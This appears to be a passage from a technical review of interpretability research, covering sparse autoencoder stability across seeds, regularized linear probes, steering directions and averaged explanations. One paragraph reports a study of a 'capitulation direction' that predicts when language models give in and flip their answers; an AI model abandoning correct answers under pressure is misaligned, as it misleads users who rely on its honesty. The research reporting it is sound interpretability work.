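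To separate the effect of the starting point from that of the restriction on directions, Brzozowski and Chung also started ordinary TopK SAEs from the cluster centers. The table gives the distance between two runs, which is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of their matched latents.

| SAE | DINOv2, distance | DINOv2, explained variance | Pythia 160M, distance | Pythia 160M, explained variance |
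|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAEs with a shared initialization agreed most across training runs, and they reconstructed activations better than the archetypal SAEs. The archetypal SAEs' restriction on directions was therefore unnecessary for agreement, and it reduced agreement in these tests.

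Brzozowski and Chung then gave archetypal SAEs for Pythia 160M different random starts. The distance between runs fell from about 0.88 to about 0.35 after 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts reached about 0.17 after the same amount of training. If runs converge from different starts, something in the activations is probably leading them to the same latents. Agreement between runs that started close together shows only that training didn't separate them. Brzozowski and Chung therefore reserve the word "stabilization" for convergence from different starts, and recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training instead of reporting only its final value.

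Brzozowski and Chung also found a flaw in the usual measure of agreement. Cosine similarity compares angles measured from zero, but a model's activations often cluster far from zero. For example, cluster centers at (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although they lie on opposite sides of their average, (10, 0). Subtracting the average first, called centering, gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. In Pythia 160M, centering lowered the average similarity between different cluster centers from 0.362 to 0.002. Without centering, latents that stay near the average look alike whatever they represent. Fel and colleagues report standardizing their activations, which would have solved the problem, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

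Agreement between training runs that share a starting point isn't evidence that the latents are right. A shared start is not a fault in itself. The plain gradient also comes out the same every time, and a research group that wants everyone to work with one dictionary may find such a method useful.

The ablation was also limited to pictures of rabbits for DINOv2, one layer of one language model, and default settings throughout. Brzozowski and Chung also have their own remedy, *Aligned Training* (2026), which forces each latent's encoder and decoder directions to have a dot product of 1. They did not examine the other advantages that Fel and colleagues report. One of these comes from a test that used collages of known objects and checked whether a single latent could detect each object. Relaxed archetypal SAEs averaged 94% to 96% accuracy across four image networks, against 81% to 83% for TopK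 SAEs. Because this test compares latents with a known answer, it is better evidence for the method than agreement between runs, although an ordinary SAE that starts from the same cluster centers might do equally well.

### Agreement from a smaller dictionary

Penalizing large weights is a more familiar way to make training depend less on its starting point. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a small penalty on the squared weights of TopK SAEs for Pythia 70M. These SAEs keep every decoder direction at length 1, so in practice the penalty acts on the encoder. Across three seeds, the share of live latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%.

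With 40 latents active at a time, the penalty reduced the number of live latents from 16,384 to 1,699. The smaller total explains only part of the improvement, because the number of shared latents also rose, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699).

Jedryszek and Crook also sampled 300 live latents from each SAE and used every sampled latent to steer the model on three prompts. A language model judged whether the output had moved toward the latent's described concept. The success rate was 6.3% (57 of 900 attempts) for the other SAE and 13.0% (72 of 555) for the penalized one. The penalized SAE has fewer judged attempts because 115 of its 300 latents had no valid explanation for the judge to compare the output with. Every latent sampled from the other SAE had one. If the 115 count as failures, the penalized SAE's success rate is 8.0% (72 of 900), and a difference that small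 from 6.3% could easily be due to chance.

The penalty appears to reduce coverage more than it improves quality. If the samples are representative, steering once with each live latent would succeed about 1,040 times with the ordinary SAE and about 140 times with the penalized one. Some of the lost latents may have been near-duplicates, so probably fewer concepts than latents were lost. But someone looking for a particular concept, such as a sign of deception, would be less likely to find it in the penalized SAE.

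Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mainly selects a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn much the same ones, but they did not test this. That result would be unsurprising, since small dictionaries also agree far more than large ones in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. If their suspicion is right, the penalized SAEs agree mostly because the penalty removed the latents that would have differed between runs.

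### What stable and unstable latents contribute

Whether a latent is worth keeping depends on what it does. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and a different random initialization. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a matching latent, meaning one with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a match and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

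Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off random groups of stable latents harmed both reconstruction and next-token prediction far more than switching off four times as many unstable latents, which are active less often. According to their descriptions, unstable latents often responded to fragments of words, such as "Tro" at the start of a word, while stable ones more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles.

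As a randomization test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable latents fell sharply, although many latents still had accurate descriptions. How often latents recur therefore depends on what the model learned, so recurrence is more informative than the interpretability scores that Heap and colleagues tested.

The unstable latents are not pure noise, however, because those from different runs spanned much the same subspace even though the individual latents changed. For example, suppose one SAE has latents along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has latents along (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but no latent in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any latent in the other, so a threshold of 0.7 would count all of them as unmatched.

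Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features pointed in general directions, and 20 more lay in one plane. The SAEs found the 80 in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared with a probability of only about 0.25.

In GPT-2 the shared subspace is much wider. The unstable latents had an effective dimension of about 450 to 500, or 59% to 65% of the full 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable latents. A random subspace of 450 to 500 dimensions would capture about 60% of a typical vector's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not show that every unstable latent arises this way.

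They also built a dictionary of recurring latents by pooling the latents of several SAEs, removing near-duplicates, keeping the 16,384 most likely to recur, and training the result briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, but some latents shifted during this training toward directions that recur less often. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations, so these directions presumably improved reconstruction.

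In the same experiments, greater stability within a single run came with worse reconstruction. An SAE with a ReLU and a sparsity penalty had 81% stable latents and almost no unstable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance, against 89% for a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents. The ReLU SAE's stability is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because SAEs of this type shrink activations and recovered true features poorly in Song and colleagues' synthetic data. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent. The studies may disagree partly because they had different numbers of dead latents.

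### When the most important latents recur least

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an exception to the rule that stable latents matter most. It ranks latents by how much switching each one off raises the model's prediction loss. In five models, including GPT-2, 5% to 11% of the top 50 latents recurred in another training run, compared with 47% to 63% of all latents.

In these models a single direction holds more than 93% of the variance, and a TopK SAE can reconstruct it from many different sets of latents. Suppose the direction is (1, 0, 0). One latent along it would be enough, but latents along (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, −0.6, 0), each with an activation of 0.625, also add up to it because their second entries cancel. Another run might use (0.8, 0, 0.6) and (0.8, 0, −0.6). Each latent from one run has a cosine similarity of 0.64 with each latent from the other, too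 low to count as a match. Switching off either latent in a pair disturbs the cancellation, so each looks important even though the choice of pair was arbitrary.

A small penalty on the size of the activations should make this choice less arbitrary, since the single latent needs a total activation of 1 and the pair needs 1.25. In GPT-2, such a penalty raised the share of top-50 latents that recurred across runs from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed reconstruction by less than 1%. The SAEs still used many latents partly aligned with the dominant direction, rather than a single latent for it, but they were now mostly the same ones in every run.

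Gerasimov and colleagues normalized GPT-2's activations before training, which may be why they did not see this reversal. Their finding about average latents can hold even if a few dozen of the most influential latents are artifacts of the random seed. But anyone who picks latents for a circuit by their effect on the loss will tend to pick those few dozen.

### Training length and sparsity

Reconstruction usually stops improving long before separate runs agree. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113. Reconstruction loss leveled off by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The average similarity between each latent and its closest match in another run kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs, to 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. A high score early in training can be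 misleading. Restarting dead latents raised the similarity to 0.888 at epoch 10, but it soon fell, and Liu attributes the spike to the training procedure rather than to anything the SAEs had learned.

*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that after short training, latents from different runs can be within 1.5% of the similarity expected by chance, even though reconstruction appears to have converged. With longer training, their directions become more similar, but similarity in when they activate and what they do lags behind. A study that stops training when reconstruction levels off may therefore exaggerate how unstable SAEs are.

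Sparsity matters at least as much. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia 70M, using three seeds for each value of k. They counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After 1 billion tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3.4% at k = 256. At k = 256, 69% of the latents never fired, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable.

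Paulo and Belrose, as well as Gerasimov and colleagues, found that agreement between training runs falls as k, the number of latents an SAE can use per activation, rises. This is likely because a higher k leaves more ways to rebuild the same activation. Pythia 70M's activations have 512 dimensions, so an SAE with k = 256 can use half as many latents as there are dimensions, which is hardly sparse.

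Choosing k to maximize agreement is therefore risky, although it worked well on Song and colleagues' synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that the right number of active latents for two larger language models was about 200. If the right number for Pythia 70M is also far above 64, the SAEs with k = 64 may agree because they all mix features in similar ways. If it is 64 or lower, their agreement is better evidence that the features are real.

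Lim and colleagues also tried to predict from one run which latents would recur. Their best single predictor was neighbor crowding, the average cosine similarity between a latent and its ten nearest neighbors in the same dictionary. Given one stable and one unstable latent, the stable one can be identified from crowding alone about 82% of the time, compared with 61% from how often each latent is active. Combining six measures gives 87%.

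Lim and colleagues had expected latents in crowded regions to be less stable, not more, because a crowded region seems to leave more freedom to choose different directions. A latent in a crowded region might also match a neighbor of its true counterpart by accident, so they compared when latents were active. The activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90, while a latent and its second-best match had a median correlation of at most 0.03. The matches therefore look genuine, and stable latents do not seem to be arbitrary directions from a shared subspace. The test provides little evidence about unstable latents. All the runs also saw their data in the same order, which probably made their latents easier to match.

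### Why training runs disagree

Too little training explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. When Gerasimov and colleagues extended training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then leveled off at about 8%.

The best-supported explanation for the remaining disagreement is that an SAE can reconstruct the same activations equally well from different sets of latents. The dominant direction in GPT-2 is a clear example, because a small change to the objective made most of the top latents recur across runs without worsening reconstruction. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* argues that the objective can create such alternatives, because the latents an SAE learns first change what is left for the others to reconstruct. If so, better optimization would not remove all the disagreement.

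Other unstable latents may correspond to no feature. Their small effect on reconstruction and prediction fits this explanation, but it also fits rare features that matter only in a few texts. A latent's failure to recur cannot distinguish these explanations, but retraining with more examples of those texts might, because a rare feature should then become easier to find.

The most direct evidence that recurring latents are real comes from transcoders. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compares pairs of transcoders that differ only in their seed, trained on one layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B. Most of the latents shared by a pair were the model's own neurons. Even a dictionary of 1 million latents had only about 22,000 stable ones, close to the layer's neuron count of 20,480, which counts the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. The model's weights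 fix its neurons, so researchers could check recurring latents against something that exists independently of the transcoder. The paper also treats recurrence as a requirement for a feature to be real, which would rule out by definition any concept that the model spreads over several neurons and that a transcoder can divide up in several ways.

### Whether matched latents have the same effect

Two latents with similar directions may still have different effects, for example because they activate on different inputs. Li (2026) tested this on the image networks DINOv2 and SigLIP in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li removed a latent's contribution from one layer, separately removed that of its match from another run, and compared how each removal changed the network's final output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter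 of the squared size of the first change.

Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the network, the layer and the size of the dictionary. No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches. Passing is therefore good evidence that two runs have found the same feature. The pass rates include poor matches because Li matched every latent, however dissimilar its partner.

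Li also calculated how much two latents' contributions differ at the layer itself. Relative to the first latent's contribution, the squared error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ,

where c is the cosine similarity of their directions, ρ measures how closely their activations match across inputs, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Requiring this error to be at most 0.25 predicted whether a pair would pass in all but 1.3% of cases or fewer. If two latents have identical activations, then r and ρ are both 1, and c must be at least 0.875. At the usual matching threshold of 0.7, the error would be 0.6. The shares of matching latents reported in most studies therefore probably overstate how often one run's latents could stand in for another's.

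## Whether regularizing a probe brings it closer to what the model uses

Unlike an SAE, a linear probe with a weight penalty hardly depends on its seed, but it depends on the training examples and the size of the penalty. Researchers add the penalty to make the probe vary less between samples and to improve its accuracy on new data. Many then assume that the model uses the probe's direction.

The claim that regularizing a probe brings it closer to what the model uses needs separate evidence. A property is decodable if some probe can predict it from the activations, and a probe's direction is reproducible if training on new examples gives nearly the same direction. Both conditions may hold even when the model uses neither the property nor the direction. The model uses a direction only if changing the activations along it changes the model's behavior.

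### Control tasks and selectivity

Early probing studies mostly addressed decodability. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out that a flexible probe can score well by learning the task itself. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to tag each word's part of speech. They also designed a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. Knowledge of grammar doesn't help with random tags, so a probe has to memorize them word by word. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones.

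| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1% | 67.3% | 29.8 |
| Linear, weights limited to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All six probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but they differed greatly in how much they could memorize. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs and units during training, was the most popular way to regularize probes. It helped the linear probe but not the one with a hidden layer. Smaller hidden layers, fewer training examples and a penalty on large weights all raised selectivity with little loss of accuracy, though only at some settings. On a harder task, predicting which word another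 word depends on grammatically, training on fewer examples reduced accuracy considerably.

Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognizing individual words.

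However, accuracy on random tags also depends partly on the activations, because a random tag is determined only by which word it belongs to, and the activations contain that information. This problem affected *Probing via Prompting* (2022), in which a probe built from prompts got 74.5% of random tags right. That made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments indicated the opposite.

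Researchers still use control tasks. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from a model's written reasoning to predict which ones will help when patched into a direct answer. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position and trains probes on them with the same penalty. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels, so they detect more than position.

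### Whether to prefer the most accurate probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the preference for simple probes. They defined the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between a property T and a representation R, which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. Any probe gives a lower bound:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R) ≥ H(T) − (the probe's cross-entropy loss).

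H(T) is the uncertainty about T without R, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The better the probe predicts, the closer the bound is to the true value, so a penalty that worsens predictions on new data only makes the estimate worse. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning a task and a representation encoding it.

Pimentel and colleagues accept the argument's awkward conclusion that a model's activations contain no more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence itself does, since processing the sentence cannot add any. Researchers are probably interested in how easily that information can be extracted, which mutual information doesn't measure.

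Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a measure that does. Imagine sending the labels to someone who already has the activations:

1. Send the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe. With 45 possible tags, each label costs log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. Use the probe's predictions to compress the next block. A label that the probe gave a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit, and one that it gave 1/8 costs 3 bits.
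4. Retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until all the labels have been sent.

The total number of bits is the description length. It is short if a probe can learn the task from few examples. Voita and Titov also computed a second version, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights, and got similar results. They argue that earlier studies measured the same thing indirectly by limiting a probe's size or its training data.

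On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, one probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). But the description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, was 302,000 for the random tags and 173,000 for the real ones. On this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of ten probe designs, while description length was shorter for the real tags with all ten. Description length was also more stable across seeds. Accuracy was higher on the first layer than on the second with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% against 97.48%), but the layers' description lengths were clearly separated with all five seeds.

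The stable quantity here is a score for how easily a probe can learn a property. Two probes with equally short descriptions can still point in different directions, and neither measure depends on what the model's later layers do with the information.

### How a penalty changes a probe's direction

Let d be the difference between the average activations of examples with and without a property. Let S be the covariance within each class, which describes how examples of the same class vary. A good direction w separates the two classes' scores while keeping the scores within each class close together. One way to find it is to fix the gap between the average scores at 1, then minimize the spread plus a penalty on the squared weights:

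minimize wᵀSw + λ‖w‖², with w·d = 1.

Setting the derivative to zero shows that (S + λI)w must be a multiple of d, so

w ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹ d.

Ridge regression, which fits the class labels by least squares with the same kind of penalty, gives the same family of directions. With plenty of data, logistic regression without a penalty gives the λ = 0 direction, provided both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance.

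Suppose the activations have two coordinates, h₁ and h₂, with S = diag(1, 0.01) and d = (1, 0.1). In each coordinate, the gap between the classes equals one standard deviation, so both separate the classes equally well. Without a penalty, the probe's direction is (1, 0.1/0.01) = (1, 10). With λ = 0.1, the two weights are equal. With a very large λ, the direction approaches (1, 0.1), so the penalty has reversed which coordinate has the larger weight, although neither is more informative. For Gaussian classes of equal size, this very large λ also lowers the accuracy from 76% to 69%, because the probe nearly ignores h₂.

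The data don't determine which coordinate the model uses. One model's next layer might read h₁, and another's might read 10h₂. Both h₁ and 10h₂ have a class gap of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the two models have identical activations, any given penalty produces the same probe for both, and that probe can match at most one of them.

The penalty helps when a third coordinate has a variance of 0.0001 and no real difference between the classes. In a sample of 50 examples per class, chance alone produces a gap of about 0.002 between the class means. Without a penalty, this coordinate gets a weight of about 0.002/0.0001 = 20, twice the largest real weight, and a new sample could easily reverse its sign. With λ = 0.1, its weight is about 0.02, while the other two weights are 0.91 each. The penalty makes the direction reproducible by reducing its variance across samples, but it also changes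 the relative weights of the two real coordinates. Whether this adds bias depends on which coordinate the model uses.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar problem with a logistic probe that distinguishes true from false statements. Across four settings, from a strong penalty to none, training accuracy stayed between 0.98 and 1.00, but the features with the largest weights depended heavily on the penalty. The paper therefore uses a different truth direction that has no penalty to choose. This removes the instability caused by the penalty, but it is not evidence that the model uses the new direction.

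Sparse probing regularizes in another way, by restricting the probe to one or a few SAE latents. If an SAE had one latent for h₁ and another for h₂, each alone would give 69% accuracy, so chance differences in the sample would decide which one the probe picked. The choice also depends on the SAE's seed. Korznikov and colleagues showed with frozen SAEs that high accuracy is weak evidence that the model uses the chosen latent's direction.

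### The weights that read a signal and the pattern that carries it

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warned that a large weight on a channel does not mean that the channel contains the signal. A surgeon who read the weights as a map of brain function might operate in the wrong place. Suppose channel 1 records a brain signal plus interference from the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract channel 2 from channel 1, so the weights are (1, −1), and channel 2's weight is as large as channel 1's even though channel 2 contains no brain signal.

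In Haufe and colleagues' second example, the classes differ by d = (3, 0), so only channel 1 contains information about the class. But because noise in the two channels is correlated, the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), which puts more weight on the channel without the signal. Haufe and colleagues distinguish these weights from the activation pattern, which shows how strongly each channel carries the signal. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the data gives the pattern, here (1, 0).

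For two classes, the pattern is proportional to d, and a heavily penalized probe also approaches this direction. In this example, λ = 1 already moves the weights from (1, 2) to about (1, 0.26). An L2 penalty therefore moves a probe's weights away from those that best decode a signal and toward the pattern that carries it.

The weights sometimes describe what a network uses better than the pattern does. If the network's next layer subtracts channel 2 from channel 1 to cancel the heartbeat, it uses channel 2, and the weights (1, −1) describe that layer exactly. The pattern instead describes how the activations change when the signal changes. Unlike a surgeon, someone studying a neural network can change the activations freely and see what happens.

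### Removing a property from the activations

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (*Amnesic Probing*, 2020) tested whether BERT, another early language model, uses the grammatical properties that probes can decode from it. They trained a linear classifier for a property, removed the directions it used from the activations, and repeated this on what was left until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

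| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

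Word prediction was about 94% before any removal. BERT evidently relied on information about parts of speech, but it predicted words just as well without linearly decodable information about where phrases start. The result for dependencies is much weaker evidence, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions leaves almost nothing, and removing random dimensions instead was nearly as damaging. Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance across six properties, but six is too few to rule one out.

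The phrase result also depends on whether BERT can see the word it is predicting, as it could in the setting these figures come from. When the word was hidden, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than removing random directions, which lowered it to 57.3%.

Amnesic probing tests whether a model uses a property, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the direction a particular probe finds. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 36 directions before linear classifiers could no longer predict whether a word starts a phrase, even though this is a yes-or-no property. A model could therefore use the property without relying on the single direction a probe finds.

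*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tests the effect of removing a single direction that predicts when a model will give in and flip its answer. In the three models tested, the probes for this direction scored 0.632, 0.710 and 0.778. Removing the direction reduced flips only in the model with the highest-scoring probe, by 4.8 percentage points. The lowest-scoring probe still beat chance by a statistically significant margin, so significance alone is a poor guide to whether a direction affects the model's behavior. Three models are too few to establish a threshold score above which removal reduces flips.

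### Choosing the penalty by its effect on the model

The most direct test of regularization comes from Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*. They fitted linear regression probes with different penalties and checked whether changing the activations along each probe's direction had the right effect. They first worked out the probe's weight on each principal component, one of the uncorrelated directions into which activations can be divided:

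weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples. Without a penalty, a component that barely varies can get a huge weight from a tiny covariance, as in the example with the third coordinate.

They ran one test on a small transformer trained on sequences from a process with three hidden states, whose correct probabilities are known exactly, and another on the language model Llama-2-7B, using the birth years of people born in the 20th century. For Llama, they replaced one person's activation along the probe's direction with another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth moved to the second person's. They also used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a direction specifically to have the right effect.

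| Model and direction | Decoding error | Error after intervention | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, no penalty | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Small transformer, best penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B, no penalty | 0.07 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B, best penalty | 0.25 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B, DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 0° |

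In both models, the probes without a penalty decoded best, but intervening along their directions had almost no effect. For Llama, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best penalized probe achieved about 91% of DAS's improvement, although the probe's direction came from decoding alone and Emneby and colleagues used interventions only to choose the penalty.

Testing probes on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the unpenalized probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on others. It would not have exposed the problem in the small transformer, where the unpenalized probe was about ten times as accurate as the penalized one on new sequences but had no effect on the model. Emneby and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the penalty by the probe's effect on the model rather than by its accuracy. In Llama, this effect weakened again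 when the penalty was increased beyond its best value.

The intervention may be a weaker test of directions along which activations barely vary. Swapping values between people changes the activations about 14 times less along Llama's unpenalized direction than along the penalized one. A model can still use such a direction if its next layer gives it a large weight, like the layer that reads 10h₂. Emneby and colleagues also searched combinations of the 100 components with the largest weights in the unpenalized probe and found none with a real effect. Those components account for only 35% of the probe's squared weight, so the search is inconclusive. The result for language models also comes from one property in one model, and even DAS removed only about half of the error.

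### The best direction for decoding and the best for steering

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the family (S + λI)⁻¹d in three newer language models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used each direction to detect true statements or positive reviews and to steer the model. Stronger steering increases both intended and unintended changes, so they compared directions at the strength where each changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

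Decoding worked best when λ was close to the average variance within a class. At that λ, a random example with the property scored higher than one without it 96% to 98% of the time. This fell to between 60% and 89% for the mean difference d, which is the direction the probe approaches as the penalty λ grows. Steering worked best when λ was 10 to 316 times the average variance. For truthfulness, the best decoding direction had only 21% to 64% of the mean difference's steering effect. For sentiment, the best decoding direction steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered better than either. This advantage of the in-between directions disappeared in two of the three models when the texts used for decoding matched those used for steering.

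These results fit earlier work. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) introduced mass-mean probing, which uses the difference between class means, and reported that it identifies truth directions better than other linear probes. Sadeghi and Becker cite it among earlier comparisons in which steering with the mean difference could work better than steering with a trained probe.

Decoding directions also transferred between models better than steering directions did. Sadeghi and Becker translated directions from one model to another with a linear map fitted on neutral text. The translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance performance. The translated mean differences usually did worse, keeping 44% to 93% of the steering effect. Part of that loss may come from the map, which fitted the texts about truthfulness and sentiment less well than neutral text. Still, a direction that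 decodes well across models is not necessarily the best one for changing their behavior.

Successful steering with the mean difference does not show which direction the next layer reads, either. Moving the activations by d shifts any linear reading by the difference between the class means in that reading. In the two-coordinate example, adding d = (1, 0.1) raises both h₁ and 10h₂ by 1, so it steers both models equally well. A push of the same length along the unpenalized direction, (1, 10), raises h₁ by only 0.1 but 10h₂ by 10. The mean difference is a safe choice for steering because it works whichever coordinate the model uses, but finding out which one it uses would require changing h₁ and h₂ separately.

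## Whether an average of explanations is true of any one model

Averaging makes almost any explanation more stable, but what the average describes depends on what varied between the explanations. The simplest case is repeated runs of one tool on one model and one input. LIME, for example, blanks out random parts of an image and fits a linear model to the network's responses, so two runs on the same photo can give different maps. Because the network and the photo stay the same, averaging the maps reduces only LIME's sampling noise, not any bias that every run shares.

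Averaging explanations over different tools, retrained models or inputs can change what is being explained. Two tools may measure different properties, two retrained models are different functions, and one model may process two inputs in different ways. The average can then describe the group accurately without being true of any member.

### Two interchangeable inputs

Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, have the same value in every training example. Half of all training runs produce the model f = x₁, whose gradient is (1, 0), and half produce f = x₂, whose gradient is (0, 1). The average gradient over n trained models approaches (0.5, 0.5) as n grows, and each component has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. This is 0.05 for 100 models, so two teams that each trained 100 models would get nearly the same average.

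The average is true of the training procedure, which is equally likely to produce either model, but not of any single model. Raising x₁ alone by 1 changes a model's output by 1 or 0, not by the average of 0.5. For unit changes to one input at a time, the average has an infidelity of 0.25 for every model, while each model's own gradient has an infidelity of 0. Training more models makes the average more stable but doesn't reduce this error.

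The average also doesn't show how the models differ. If every run had produced 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ instead, the average would still be (0.5, 0.5), but the variance of each score across models would be 0 rather than 0.25. Anyone who averages explanations over retrained models should therefore also report their spread.

The average is exact if people deploy the models together as an ensemble. When the ensemble averages the outputs of its n models, its gradient is the average of their gradients, so the averaged explanation is both stable and faithful to the ensemble.

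### Averaging over different tools

Rieger and Hansen (2019), in *Aggregating explanation methods for stable and robust explainability*, averaged the maps of five methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. They first scaled each map so that its scores added up to 1. Assuming that a true map T exists, they proved that

average squared error of the maps = squared error of the average map + disagreement,

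where disagreement is the average squared distance between each map and the average map. Disagreement is never negative, so the average map is at least as accurate as the typical one.

This equation holds for any T. Even if T were a picture of a cat, the average map would be at least as close to it as the individual maps are on average. The proof therefore gives no reason to think that any of the maps is close to the truth. It also doesn't show that the average is more accurate than the best method. If the true score is 3 and two tools return 3 and 7, their average has a squared error of 4, which is lower than the tools' mean squared error of 8 but higher than the first tool's error of 0.

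Averaging is also a problem when the methods measure different things, because there is no single quantity for the average to estimate. Take f = min(x₁, 1) + x₂ at the point (2, 1). The gradient is (0, 1), because a small change to x₁ has no effect. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives (1, 1), because setting either input to zero lowers the output by 1. Scaled to sum to 1, these are (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Their average, (0.25, 0.75), describes neither the effect of a small change nor the effect of setting an input to zero.

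Averages nevertheless did well in tests on ImageNet. Rieger and Hansen removed the highest-scoring segments of each image one after another and measured how quickly the network's output fell. An average that gives less weight to pixels on which the methods disagree scored highest on all five networks, beating the best single method by 0.1 to 3.4 points. The best single method was Grad-CAM for three networks, guided backpropagation for one and SmoothGrad for one. An average is therefore a sensible choice for someone who doesn't know which method suits their network. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the average was only about as good as the best single methods.

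Averaging also made maps harder to manipulate. An attacker who knew which methods went into the average altered images to make their maps resemble a chosen target. The correlation with the target rose by 0.54 for an average of three methods, compared with 0.74 to 0.82 for single methods. However, both averages included guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same in Adebayo and colleagues' tests when the network had random weights, so part of each average may depend very little on what the network learned.

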